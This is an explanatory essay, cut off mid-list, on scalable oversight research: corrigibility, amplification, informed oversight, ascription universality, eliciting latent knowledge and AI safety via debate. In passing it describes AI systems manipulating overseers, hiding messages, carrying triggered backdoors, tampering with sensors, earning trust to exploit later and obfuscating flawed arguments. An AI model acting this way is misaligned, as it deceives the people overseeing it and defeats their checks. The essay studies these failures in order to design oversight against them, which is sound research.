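Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood Christiano's use of "corrigible". He had thought it required a system to model its user about as well as a person would. Christiano said that he had meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, with no minimum level of ability, and that his earlier writing had been unclear. A clumsy overseer can be corrigible in this sense, so Dai's premise about corrigibility is much weaker. The clarification doesn't affect his premise about understanding requests, and Christiano counted such understanding as part of the competence that a system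 needs to stay in the basin of attraction.

How much competence that takes depends on how often honest mistakes are catastrophic. zhukeepa expected a well-meaning system with alien ways of thinking to make catastrophic mistakes by default when it took on broad, open-ended tasks. Christiano thought they would be quite rare, because a system could spot most high-stakes decisions from simple facts about what is irreversible and how many resources are involved. For example, it could recognise that an agreement binding all of its future behaviour is a big deal without a subtle understanding of human values. This seems right for decisions that are individually large. It is less reassuring about many small misreadings in the same direction, and neither of them had data on how common those would be.

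Avoiding incorrigible behaviour may itself take judgement. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, who had already criticised amplification, imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The old man won't get through all of them, so the valet can sway the will by choosing which photographs go on top. It is hard to say what a fair selection would be if the employer claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery. The same problem arises if the employer is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a false picture of what he was like then. Armstrong argues that the valet can't know which influence is improper without first working out what the employer really values.

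Christiano replied that one can judge the valet by what he is trying to do. The employer asks what he hopes to achieve, and follows up with related questions. Either the answers are honest, and the employer can correct anything he dislikes, or the valet has to build an elaborate web of lies, which is a much more blatant failure. Armstrong noted that a scheming valet could say he was helping his employer write the will as well as possible, and that this wouldn't even be a lie. The test works best against deliberate deception that leaves inconsistencies behind. It does little about a valet who sways the will without meaning to, and Christiano's definition leaves that valet corrigible. (Dai raised a related worry about systems that argue honestly but have poor philosophical judgement.)

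### Good parts and bad wholes

Even if every copy had excellent judgement about its own piece of work, the group might not behave well. Christiano said his plan still had to establish, among other things, that the group is corrigible as long as all of its members are. He told Dai that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that even one person with good intentions, working alone, can carry out a long computation that turns out to be unaligned. He hoped to show that alignment survives each round of amplification but said that the argument "isn't trivial". He might have to require more of each copy than alignment, or change how amplification combines the copies.

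In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong questions whether "preserving alignment" is the right goal, because systems are aligned only on certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong grants that some process could ensure that if the model from one round is aligned on its tasks, using the policies available to it, then the next model is also aligned on those tasks with those policies. But people want to give the new model harder tasks and more policies to choose from, and good behaviour in the earlier round doesn't guarantee good behaviour under these new conditions.

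He also doubts that a copy can tell whether its piece of work is harmless. Killing a pigeon may be fine in a city with too many of them, but terrible if it is the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the task. This is Dai's problem again, except that the copy lacks facts about the situation, which even perfect judgement would not supply.

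Yudkowsky made the objection more general in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another while nobody sees the whole, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, so that person couldn't get the room to order the food they like. In the same way, he argued, a copy's good intentions can guide only what that copy understands.

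Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He couldn't see how such copies would invent the method, unless they were running a program that none of them understood. In that case, none of them could tell whether the program served a good purpose or a bad one.

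Christiano answered that a system becomes unaligned only because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. On this view, nobody has to understand the whole system, as long as each copy can recognise a harmful step in its own work. This is a weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's, but a copy must still recognise the harmful step from a few words, and Dai had given reasons to doubt that it could.

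Armstrong gives an example of how easily harmful optimisation could slip in without anyone intending it. A human asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan the human likes. Most busy people share this habit, but training on it rewards whatever wins approval fastest. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating the human.

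Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification has no outside score. He imagined a network whose Go moves improve somewhat the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to jump ahead to where the first would end up. If nothing tells them who won, they can't get past the opinion the first network eventually settles on. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He believes people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each of them had only a short time. But someone who thinks for a year has their feel for language all year, while a group of people who each read ten words may never have it.

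An exact imitation of a person would keep the judgment that the person can't put into words, along with their good intentions. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the proposal. Ordinary training can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it can't easily check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, so the imitator would already have to be dangerously capable. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that he relied instead on a stronger overseer that can see into the model's thinking, and on ways to find the situations in which the model would behave terribly. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

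The objection closest to Dai's concerns intelligence that people don't put into words. Yudkowsky argued that a person who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it is missing something essential. An overseer who approves reasoning step by step would therefore have to approve steps such as acquiring an intuition for Go. Anyone who knew which of those steps were safe, and how they add up to intelligence, could build a safe system directly, without the recursion.

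Christiano largely agreed. Any safe way to amplify could probably also produce, without amplification, an AI system that is safe but needs a great deal of computing power, and he called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came before AlphaZero. Its designers needed a search method that would play perfectly given unlimited computing power, as well as training to make it fast enough to use. They had such a method for Go, but nobody has shown that people passing each other short questions would reach good answers, however long they took.

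## What would it mean for the overseer to know everything the model knows?

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still be unable to judge its work. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives the example of a model that solves a sudoku with many possible solutions, then outputs only one corner of its solution. The overseer wants to reward the model only if that corner belongs to some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the model's corner is part of a valid one.

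The same thing happens if the overseer wants pictures of cats without secret messages in them. An overseer who can't detect the messages has to score a picture the same whether or not it contains one, so training does nothing to discourage them. In both examples the overseer lacks a fact the model used, and being smarter doesn't supply it. Informed oversight means that the overseer knows everything the model knows about how good its answer is. jessicat considers letting the overseer watch how the model thinks, but the overseer would then have to understand the model's internal design.

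In the transit question, a model that recommends design A may have learned along the way that the design needs a bridge nobody will pay for. An overseer who doesn't know about the bridge would reward the recommendation. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer who would always know such facts. He calls the property "ascription universality". He chose this awkward name partly to save better names for better definitions.

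### Reading beliefs off a computation

Christiano finds out what the overseer believes by asking it. If he asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and the overseer answers "probably", he counts that as its belief. This wouldn't work for someone who lies or speaks only Spanish. But knowledge that doesn't affect the overseer's answers is no use for supervision, so it makes sense not to count it.

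A model's answers may leave out what matters, so Christiano considers several other ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. Someone could show a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its move how highly it values a pawn. Or they could look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one might say it knows the number is prime. This is hard to make precise, because a prime number couldn't have been composite. One could also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program, such as the part that arranges data in memory.

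Ascribing beliefs to a program doesn't imply that it has a mind. One commenter's example was that quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, believes that 5 is less than 6. Christiano requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable ascription would produce, without trying to decide which ascription is right, even for a person.

Ascribing beliefs to a computation is reasonable, roughly, if the ascription doesn't supply the hard reasoning behind those beliefs. Someone who proves a theorem and then credits the result to a pocket calculator has learned nothing about the calculator. Christiano has no sharper test, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. He doesn't mind silly ascriptions, because they don't make the overseer's task harder. For example, one can say that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please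 God, but nobody would expect those beliefs to be accurate. A computation is hard to match only if it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

Another commenter objected that a program's outputs don't determine its beliefs, so the interpreter is prescribing them. Considering every reasonable ascription partly answers this, since nobody then has to find the correct one. But the answer depends heavily on which ascriptions count as reasonable. If the list left out the one that would reveal a hidden plan, an overseer could meet the definition without knowing about the plan.

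### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Being better informed doesn't make anyone more accurate about everything, because even true information moves some beliefs the wrong way. Suppose a die has landed on two. Someone who learns only that the number is even will raise their probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an outside observer. The overseer's beliefs E₁ dominate the model's beliefs E₂ if

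E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols have these meanings:

- E is what the observer expects. For a yes-or-no question, this is simply the observer's probability of a yes.
- E₁ and E₂ are the corresponding expectations of the overseer and the model, so E₁[X] is the overseer's estimate of X.
- X is any quantity with an upper and a lower limit. It could be 1 if design A attracts more passengers than design B, and 0 if it doesn't.
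- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about what the overseer and the model believe, about X or anything else.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, the observer's estimate of X equals the estimate the observer expects the overseer to give. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer puts the chance that A attracts more passengers at about 0.7, while the model puts it at about 0.2. An observer who accepts dominance then also puts the chance at about 0.7, with no adjustment toward the model's figure, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the model to 0.2.

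This requires more than being right as often as one claims to be. The last two columns of the table give two views the observer might take of 1,000 equally likely cases.

| Overseer's estimate | Model's estimate | Cases | A attracts more, if the overseer dominates | A attracts more, if the overseer is only well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 300 | 210 | 240 |
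| 0.3 | 0.2 | 400 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 200 | 60 | 100 |

On both views, A attracts more passengers in 280 of the 400 cases where the overseer's estimate is 0.7, which is exactly 70 per cent. But in the last column, an observer who also learns that the model's estimate is 0.2 should put the probability at 0.4, so the model's estimate reflects information missing from the overseer's.

A property is nice if it is simple to define and depends on only finitely many estimates, each known to within some margin. "The overseer's estimate is between 0.69 and 0.71" is an example. Quantities that depend on the overseer's own beliefs are harder to handle. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Then no estimate of X can be right. Christiano suggests that one would at least have to require continuity, so that small changes in belief have small effects. For example,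 if X is instead 1 minus the overseer's estimate of X, an estimate of one half is right.

Dominance also depends on how a computation reaches its results. Two programs can output the same number, one because its programmer typed it in and the other because it did a lot of relevant computation. An observer may trust the second program but not the first.

If the condition holds, informed oversight follows. Let U(A) and U(B) be how good two plans are, and suppose the overseer rewards the model according to E₁[U]. When the overseer rates A more than 0.1 above B, the observer also expects A to be better by more than 0.1, and learning the model's private expectation wouldn't change that. An overseer who dominates the model will also know about any backdoor that would work in a computer the model designs.

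Christiano says this describes what the observer expects and doesn't guarantee that no trick will succeed. A model can get lucky by relying on an assumption that seems silly to the overseer but turns out to be true. Someone who searches through enough models may also find one that fools the overseer. In that case, Christiano would apply the requirement to the whole search, not just to the model it found.

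An overseer could also know everything the model knows without knowing what it will do. Suppose training has produced a model that behaves well until somebody factors a certain 617-digit number. The model may contain nothing today that could reasonably be called a belief about how it will behave afterward, so knowing everything it knows wouldn't be enough to predict the change.

### An overseer that grows with its task

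For any overseer, some computation will be too sophisticated. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], in which the overseer's resources depend on the computation C it judges. The family is ascription universal, from a given observer's viewpoint, if for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C.

A[C] should need only slightly more resources than C. Christiano compares this to the modest slowdown when a universal Turing machine runs another machine's program. For one version of HCH, he hopes that a tree with a budget of kn could dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 2, supervising a tree with a budget of one million operations would take two million, and supervising that supervisor would take four million.

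He distinguishes an idealised kind of overseer from a practical one. The idealised kind depends only on how complex C is and assumes perfect optimisation. One candidate is a debate between two perfect debaters. Another uses HCH in two steps. HCH first scores every possible piece of advice on a question, up to about the length of C's description, and a perfect search finds the highest-scoring piece. HCH then answers the question using that advice. The advice could describe the method C uses, so HCH wouldn't have to discover it on its own.

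Nobody can run a perfect search, so a practical overseer is allowed to inspect C. If C is the training of a neural network, the overseer might consult individual training examples and use interpretability tools (methods for finding out what goes on inside a model) to see how the network relates to them. The overseer is trying to understand the whole training process, not only the finished network. This matters if harmful planning happened during training and only its results remain. A lookup table of those results might contain no beliefs worth ascribing, even though planning produced every entry.

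This leaves two things to establish: that the procedure would be universal if the optimisation were perfect, and that interpretability or joint training can substitute for perfect optimisation. Christiano concentrates on the first but is not confident about either. He thinks none of his candidates is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. He also expects every idealised candidate to fail unless the people in it receive only a restricted set of inputs.

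### Programs that work for reasons nobody has stated

The condition is harder to meet than it may look. The overseer can't ignore a model's rule of thumb just because nobody understands it and an observer has no obvious reason to trust it. Christiano shows why by describing a computation that starts from labelled photographs, searches through simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new photograph.

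Suppose a program has labelled 10,000 photographs correctly and labels the next one "dog" with 99 per cent confidence. The overseer, who can't understand the program, answers 50 per cent. An observer who knows the program's record will trust the program's answer over the overseer's, so the overseer doesn't dominate the program. The program may also have internal findings that help it succeed, for example that the photograph contains a curve often found in pictures of dogs. The observer has reason to trust these too, so the overseer must know about them. Since much of machine learning consists of searching for something that predicts well, the overseer will face this problem constantly.

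How hard it is to catch up depends on the kind of program the search has found. Christiano starts with a program that makes short deductions from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the same deductions and work out how well the axioms explain the training data. Suppose HCH initially gives the axiom about Bob a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that a prediction based on it is correct for each hand of poker with probability 0.9 if the axiom is true and 0.5 if it is false. After ten correct predictions in a row, the evidence favours the axiom by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, and its probability rises to 78 per cent. HCH can then use the axiom to reach the program's other conclusions.

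HCH's task is harder if the program predicts by simulating a physical situation. HCH can again learn from the program's record that the simulation is accurate, but it may not know what the simulation implies. In Christiano's extreme case, the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. It might be reasonable to ascribe beliefs about both of them to the program, but no line of its code refers to a person. HCH would have to search for a rule that connects arrangements of atoms to facts about people, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. He hopes that this search won't be much harder than the one that found the physics, because physics that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and if the search turns out to be much harder, it would take more computation than a universal overseer has.

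### A forecast from a matrix

Christiano's third case is a style of reasoning that people don't use. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each row, and the matching column, stands for a yes-or-no proposition. The program imposes certain constraints that the entries would have to satisfy if each were the probability that two propositions are both true. From all the matrices that satisfy these constraints, it picks the one with the largest log determinant, which is the logarithm of a single number computed from all the entries. The forecast is the entry for "the market will rise" paired with itself.

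A tiny version shows that this isn't arbitrary. Let a be the probability that the market rises, and let the only other proposition be one that is certainly true. The matrix then has the rows (a, a) and (a, 1). Its determinant is a − a², which is largest at a = 1/2, so with no information the forecast is 50 per cent. Now add the proposition that bank shares will soar, with probability b, and suppose that this would guarantee a rise in the market. The determinant becomes

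b(1 − a)(a − b)

which is largest when a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. There are three possibilities: both things happen, only the market rises, or neither happens. The method has given each of them a probability of one third, which seems sensible.

With hundreds of propositions, nobody could work out the grounds for a forecast by looking at the matrix like this. Christiano chose the example because there is an argument for why the method should tend to work, but he doesn't think an overseer could rely on having it. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow may be much longer than the program. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument in its favour. Without an argument, the overseer must learn from the method's success that it works, as it learned about Bob's twitch.

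Learning what the other entries of the matrix stand for, and whether to believe them, is much harder than learning that the forecasts are good. Christiano imagines a careful reasoner choosing between two explanations. The first is that the matrix happens to obey constraints that fit what people know about the world and, separately, happens to produce good forecasts. The second is that the real situation tends to resemble the matrix with the largest determinant, which would explain both facts at once. He hopes the second will be the simpler explanation exactly when people would, on reflection, believe the matrix. He calls this pretty speculative, partly because he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that applies here.

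Some computations deserve trust before they have a track record. Someone who writes a program that accepts only proofs approved by a proof checker can rely on it without years of results. Similarly, a trained model f might design a new method of reasoning g and start using it with hardly any testing. Christiano thinks the overseer can handle this if it already dominates f, because it then knows whatever good reasons f has for expecting g to work. He is tentatively optimistic about such cases, and much more worried about methods like the matrix, where the only reason to trust them is that they have worked.

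### The Ramanujan challenge

A person can also be right in ways nobody else can follow. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu gives the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an example. In one story, a friend asks Ramanujan about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The friend wants to know which house it is and how many houses are on the street.

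The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, which anyone can check by adding the house numbers on each side to get 20,706. But Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a number written as nested fractions, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. (The continued fraction for √2 works. Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5 and 17/12, and multiplying the top of each by the bottom gives houses 6, 35 and 204.) When his friend asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

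Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that step-by-step verbal reasoning is enough to verify them. He doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them, because as far as he knows no later mathematician has reasoned as Ramanujan did. If an AI theorem-prover worked like Ramanujan, HCH might be able to confirm its theorems without knowing what it knew. Zhu takes this to mean that HCH wouldn't be universal, though he says he may have misunderstood the requirement.

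One reply was that HCH could take the theorem-prover apart, work out why it succeeds, and reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but saw no reason it should be quick. HCH might first need a good theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics (logical induction is one attempt), and then have to recognise a rough version of that theory in convoluted code. The amount of oversight needed could grow much faster than the prover. If a prover takes a million steps and each needs ten steps of oversight, the total is ten million. If oversight instead grows with the square of the number of steps, the total is a trillion.

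It isn't clear that HCH has to go this far. In the practical version of universality, the overseer can run the prover and rely on its intuition because of its record. But that record doesn't show whether the prover is reliable when nobody can check its conclusions. Suppose 1,000 of its theorems have turned out to be correct. We would expect this whether the prover is reliable everywhere or only where people can check. If the overseer started out thinking the first was ten times as likely as the second, it should still think so after 1,000 successes, or a million. That leaves a 9 per cent chance that the prover is unreliable where people can't check. This may be tolerable if the prover merely makes mistakes there, but it is much worse if the prover earns trust in order to exploit it later. To rule that out, the overseer has to know what is happening inside the prover.

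In one application of universality, HCH uses copies of itself to look for anything dangerous in its own work. A second commenter proposed a weaker standard for this, under which HCH rejects anything it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the original budget. This standard would be safer and much easier to achieve, but it would also rule out Ramanujan and the particle accelerator.

The commenter who had worried about cost also argued that if the overseer really understands everything the model is doing, then training amounts to writing a program through small adjustments. Ordinary programming would then probably be more efficient, and amplification would have less to do with machine learning than it first appears. But universality requires only that the overseer know the facts the model knows, which can be easier than being able to write the model. For example, linear regression, which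 fits a straight line to data, finds a good line much faster than a person could by hand, but it probably doesn't know anything about the data that the person using it couldn't also know.

### Getting the model to report what it knows

If the model reported everything it knew, the overseer would have much less to reconstruct. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* discusses a second definition along these lines, under which a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs are as informative as anything one could learn by reading its beliefs in another way. This makes ascription universality a kind of honesty. The questioner tentatively suggests that an overseer who understood such a system's statements could dominate it.

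Christiano later worked on how to train for this. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use its predictions to choose actions that lead to a future that looks good. But some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so in that sense it knows about it. The task is to train the model to tell people about the tampering.

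Honest reports would spare the overseer the search for a bridging hypothesis, but they are hard to reward. People can grade the model's answers only when they know what happened. In all of those cases, a model that has learned to say what a person watching the screen would believe gets full marks, as an honest model does. The two models give different answers when someone tampers with the cameras and nobody notices.

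### Whose viewpoint?

Whether the dominance condition holds depends on who the observer is. It fails if the observer knows any fact that the overseer doesn't, even if the model doesn't know that fact either. A commenter gave the example of a random number that the observer has just thought of. The overseer can't know it, so the observer won't adopt the overseer's estimate of it.

The commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about the two sets of beliefs shouldn't change the observer's own estimate. Christiano replied with an example much like this one. Two sealed boxes contain 10 and 90 coins. The overseer and the model both know which box contains which amount, but only the observer knows that the second box is the prize box. The overseer estimates that the prize box contains 50 coins, and the observer has no better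 guess. If the observer then learns that the model expects the second box to contain 90 coins, the observer's estimate rises to 90. The weaker condition therefore fails even though the overseer knows everything the model knows.

A debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's viewpoint, but one judged by Alice can't be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. In some settings this dependence on viewpoint is harmless. Engineers at Google might conclude that their system serves its users well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree, but as Christiano says, that is true of any product.

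The problem is more serious for the impoverished overseer. If the copies in the tree find only one meaning of the sentence about the undisciplined children, the tree isn't universal from the viewpoint of a fluent reader who sees both. Christiano accepts that limiting people's inputs therefore violates universality as he defines it. One would have to evaluate the tree from a viewpoint limited in the same way, then explain why that viewpoint is good enough. He acknowledges that this risks begging the question but thinks it is probably all right.

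A commenter replied that people shouldn't by default trust a viewpoint poorer than their own, and that Christiano had given no reason to. Christiano asked him to imagine being convinced that he would think an AI system safe if he knew little chemistry. Christiano argued that he should be fairly happy with that, since the worst he would have to fear is a disaster that knowing chemistry would have let him foresee. The argument is persuasive for chemistry, which is one subject among many and has experts to consult, but less so for the feel for language and people that Dai was worried about, because an overseer uses it in judging almost every request. Christiano conceded that a good definition shouldn't lead to results about what someone ignorant of chemistry would expect, and said he expected to change the definition before anyone relied on it.

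A definition based on trust also doesn't distinguish good reasons for trust from bad ones. If the observer finds a fallacy convincing, an overseer who reasons by that fallacy can satisfy the definition.

Christiano would have preferred to compare what the overseer and the model know, but he wrote that he had no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief. Suppose one single-line program prints that there are infinitely many twin primes, and another prints that there aren't. One of them is right, but neither output is justified, so no overseer should have to match the correct one. Christiano's definition gives this result only because the observer wouldn't believe either program. An account of justified belief could give the same result without an observer.

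Christiano is optimistic that a better definition would take this route, and he thinks an account of justified belief may even be necessary to show that an overseer is universal. But he thinks philosophers have not made enough progress for this purpose, despite working on very similar problems for a long time, and he saw no immediate way to attack the problem himself. A judge trying to certify that an argument is sound faces the same difficulty, because the judge has to say which premises deserve belief.

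## Can a judge check an argument too long to read?

An overseer who doesn't know about the bridge that design A needs could learn about it from a second model that is rewarded for mentioning it. In debate, a training method based on this idea, two models argue before a judge, who rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get honest answers to questions that the judge couldn't settle alone.

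Both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks whichever model gave the most true and useful information. In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think is decisive, not every reason for and against each place.

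### One path through the tree

In the transit example, a debate would start with Alice's claim that design A is better and her answers to the three sub-questions below it. Bob picks the answer he disputes. Alice defends it with three more answers, Bob picks again, and after four choices they reach one of the 81 questions at the bottom, which the judge can settle with a timetable. The judge has then seen 13 of the 121 questions. (If Bob accepts all three answers but not what Alice concludes from them, the judge assesses that step instead.)

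Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the result is still evidence of who plays better. Likewise, if Bob is strong and wants to win, he will attack the weakest part of Alice's argument, so if that part holds up, the rest probably does too. This relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

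Irving and colleagues proved what debate could achieve with ideal players. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that can do only quick checks, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Perfect debaters can then lead this judge to the right answer on any question that a computer could settle with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. Computer scientists call this class of questions PSPACE. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to answer all such questions.

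Counting primes shows how the method works. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half she has miscounted, and Alice splits it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one split. But Bob has to know which count is wrong, and the proof assumes he can find out by counting all the primes himself.

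Human judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and they may have to check an inference that uses words they don't understand. A conclusion may rest on many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate examines only one of them. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure that this works in general. A debater may also need a method of reasoning that is new to the judge, and would first have to persuade the judge that it is sound. This might be easier if the judge already had explicit standards of reasoning.

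### Small errors and hidden flaws

Small chances of error add up, even if only the 81 bottom answers have to be right. If each answer independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁸¹, or about 0.44. A judge could correctly find each answer almost certain and still have to conclude that the argument probably contains a mistake.

Suppose that exactly one of N steps is false and neither debater knows which. Checking one step at random finds the flaw with probability 1/N. With 81 steps, that is about 1.2 per cent, and the judge would have to check 41 steps for a better than even chance of finding it. If Bob knows where the flaw is, the judge needs to check only one step. So debate saves the judge work only to the extent that the opponent can locate the flaw.

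Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a fatal error that is very hard for the opponent to locate. They had tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They improved the rules several times but couldn't fix this problem.

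Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a large number that is the product of two primes. Suppose the number has 617 digits and Alice claims it is prime. Both debaters know from the Miller-Rabin test, a fast procedure, that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal what divides it. Alice splits the possible divisors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. At most two of these claims are false. Bob has to pick a false one, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time.

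Bob could win this debate by presenting the Miller-Rabin test as an argument of his own, if the rules allowed it. This wouldn't work if the judge couldn't check his evidence, for example when a physicist senses that a derivation must have gone wrong somewhere. The judge also can't side with anyone who insists there must be a flaw, since a dishonest debater could say so about any sound argument. But if the judge always sides with whoever made the argument, a dishonest debater can win by obfuscating.

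Barnes and Christiano thought that this might limit amplification too. Amplification has no dishonest debater, but the human still splits questions and relies on the answers. Suppose the human wants to know whether the 617-digit number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a million ranges, and asks a copy of the model whether each range contains a divisor. If a copy can't find divisors, its best answer is that there are none, which is right in at least 999,998 cases. The human combines these answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the model learns to repeat that conclusion. The model may have established with another test that the number isn't prime. The overseer then lacks information that the model has, although every step looked reasonable.

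### Writing every step down

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) take this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and also drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and can still win against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge does far less work than either debater, so they call the method doubly efficient.

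They describe a task as a series of T steps that follow instructions in ordinary language. Some steps consult human judgement, which they treat as an oracle, a source of answers that nobody can see inside. Complexity theorists already knew how a single untrusted prover could convince a weak judge of the result of a very long computation. Their general results fail when the computation can consult an oracle, but adding a competing debater solves this problem.

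The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out all T steps.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any problem that can be solved in T steps, and that the number of questions for human judges stays fixed however large T is. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T. The judge's work grows in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of one question, so going from a million steps to a billion increases it by only about half. The protocol allows cross-examination, in which a fresh copy of a debater is questioned without having seen the rest of the debate. This makes a lie harder to maintain, because separate copies have to give consistent answers.

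This protocol stops the trick with the 617-digit number. Alice can no longer describe a range of candidate divisors without writing out the divisions in it. To show by division that nothing divides the number, she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, one for each candidate up to its square root, which is impossible. If she writes a shorter argument, Bob can read all of it and find the error.

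Human judges don't always agree, so a second protocol has Alice give a probability for each step. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this estimate, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

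With a noisy oracle, small errors at many steps can add up. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be "K-Lipschitz". Let O be human judgement and O′ any other source of answers. The condition is

|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question)

where P(yes) is the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes". If K is 2, shifting every human judgement by up to one percentage point changes the final probability by less than two points. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. A fixed number can still be large, though. With the constants in the published protocol, it comes to about 20 million judgements when K is 1. A version meant for use would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

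Writing the argument is the bigger problem. A model may reach an answer through short reasoning that no person could check, while the version people can check is far too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters would then have to use the short version as a guide, splitting the long version into parts and exploring only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions.

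### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

The 2025 paper goes back to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Alice is therefore the prover and Bob the estimator, and the protocol is prover-estimator debate. It runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
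2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
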